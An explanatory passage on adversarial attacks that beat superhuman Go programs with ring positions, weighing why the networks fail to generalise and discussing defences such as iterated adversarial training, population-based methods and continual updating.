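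The ratio of 18 to 1 also depends on how the researchers ran the experiment. They estimated that they could have saved 420 GPU-days in the fourth round by starting the adversary against a victim that searched less. Other rounds might have used more compute if they had continued until the adversary beat a victim that searched with many visits. A better attack method would therefore reduce the compute needed for this kind of defence as well as for the attack.

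### Why rings are hard to learn

Wu's later explanation puts less emphasis on convolution. Rings can differ in size, in whether they enclose a safe space of their own, in whether the stones inside them are alive, and in how many liberties each group has. These differences combine to produce a vast number of situations. Ordinary fights between groups are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for the network to learn. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns about ordinary groups does not transfer well enough to rings. An adversary finds one or two weak variants more or less by chance and has no incentive to find others.

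The iterated experiment fits this explanation closely. Every adversary in it used rings, but the size and position of the ring varied, as did the shape of the group inside it. The victim could beat every earlier adversary and still lose to a new one, whereas people who know how to stop one variant can stop the others almost as easily. The victim played 18% of its games against adversaries that specialised in ring positions, so a shortage of those positions can't be the whole explanation. It still failed to generalise from the variants it had seen, although weak adversaries in several rounds may have limited their variety.

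Tseng and colleagues instead suspect that the weakness comes from the lack of varied opponents in self-play. They reach this view mainly by elimination, since programs by different teams shared the weakness and replacing the convolutional network did not remove it. They acknowledge that deep learning in general could be responsible. In its summary, *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI, the institute that employed several of the researchers, also mentions the dynamics of Go itself as a possible cause.

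The transformer test is evidence against convolution as the only cause, but it does not show that self-play is the cause, because the transformer also learned by self-play. Ju and colleagues trained their networks on human games, and the convolutional one still misjudged most of the rings, so self-play is probably not necessary for the weakness. Rings are presumably rare in human games too, which favours Wu's explanation. ResTNet's better results also suggest that the type of network affects how well a program generalises, although changing it did not solve the problem.

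The two views are partly compatible, since self-play may be why the network sees so few rings, but they lead to different repairs. If Wu is right, training on a large and varied enough collection of rings should fix the weakness, even if the program otherwise continues with self-play. If the main problem is a lack of different opponents, a program trained against a varied population should learn to handle rings without anyone supplying them. An experiment that kept the network the same and changed only the opponents would help decide between the two views.

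### Population training and defences that adapt

Tseng and colleagues suggest methods that could provide such opponents. One is policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which repeatedly adds a new player trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. AlphaStar's exploiters had a similar purpose. Another is the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego. That method aims for a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It is unclear whether anyone has since trained a Go program with either method and then attacked it.

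Attacks that need less compute would also help, because training the adversaries took up most of the compute used in iterated training. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a method called MADRID that searches for situations where a program plays badly, without training an adversary. It uses quality-diversity search, which collects many different solutions instead of refining one. That could address Wu's point that an adversary settles on one or two variants. The same work describes MAESTRO, which trains players for two-player games by choosing their opponents and environments together. Neither result is evidence about rings, since a method that works in other games might not find them in Go.

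Another proposal is to let the victim keep learning while someone attacks it. All the adversaries in these experiments trained against frozen copies, so they could repeat a successful attack thousands of times. A victim that kept learning could respond much sooner, and the amount of compute used in iterated training suggests that it could often keep up, at least against variants of an attack it had already seen.

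Updating a program in response to attacks would work best if people could play it only through its developer's server. With KataGo, an attacker could train against a private copy and use the finished attack before the public version was trained against it. Updates would then limit how long the attack kept working but not prevent the first losses.
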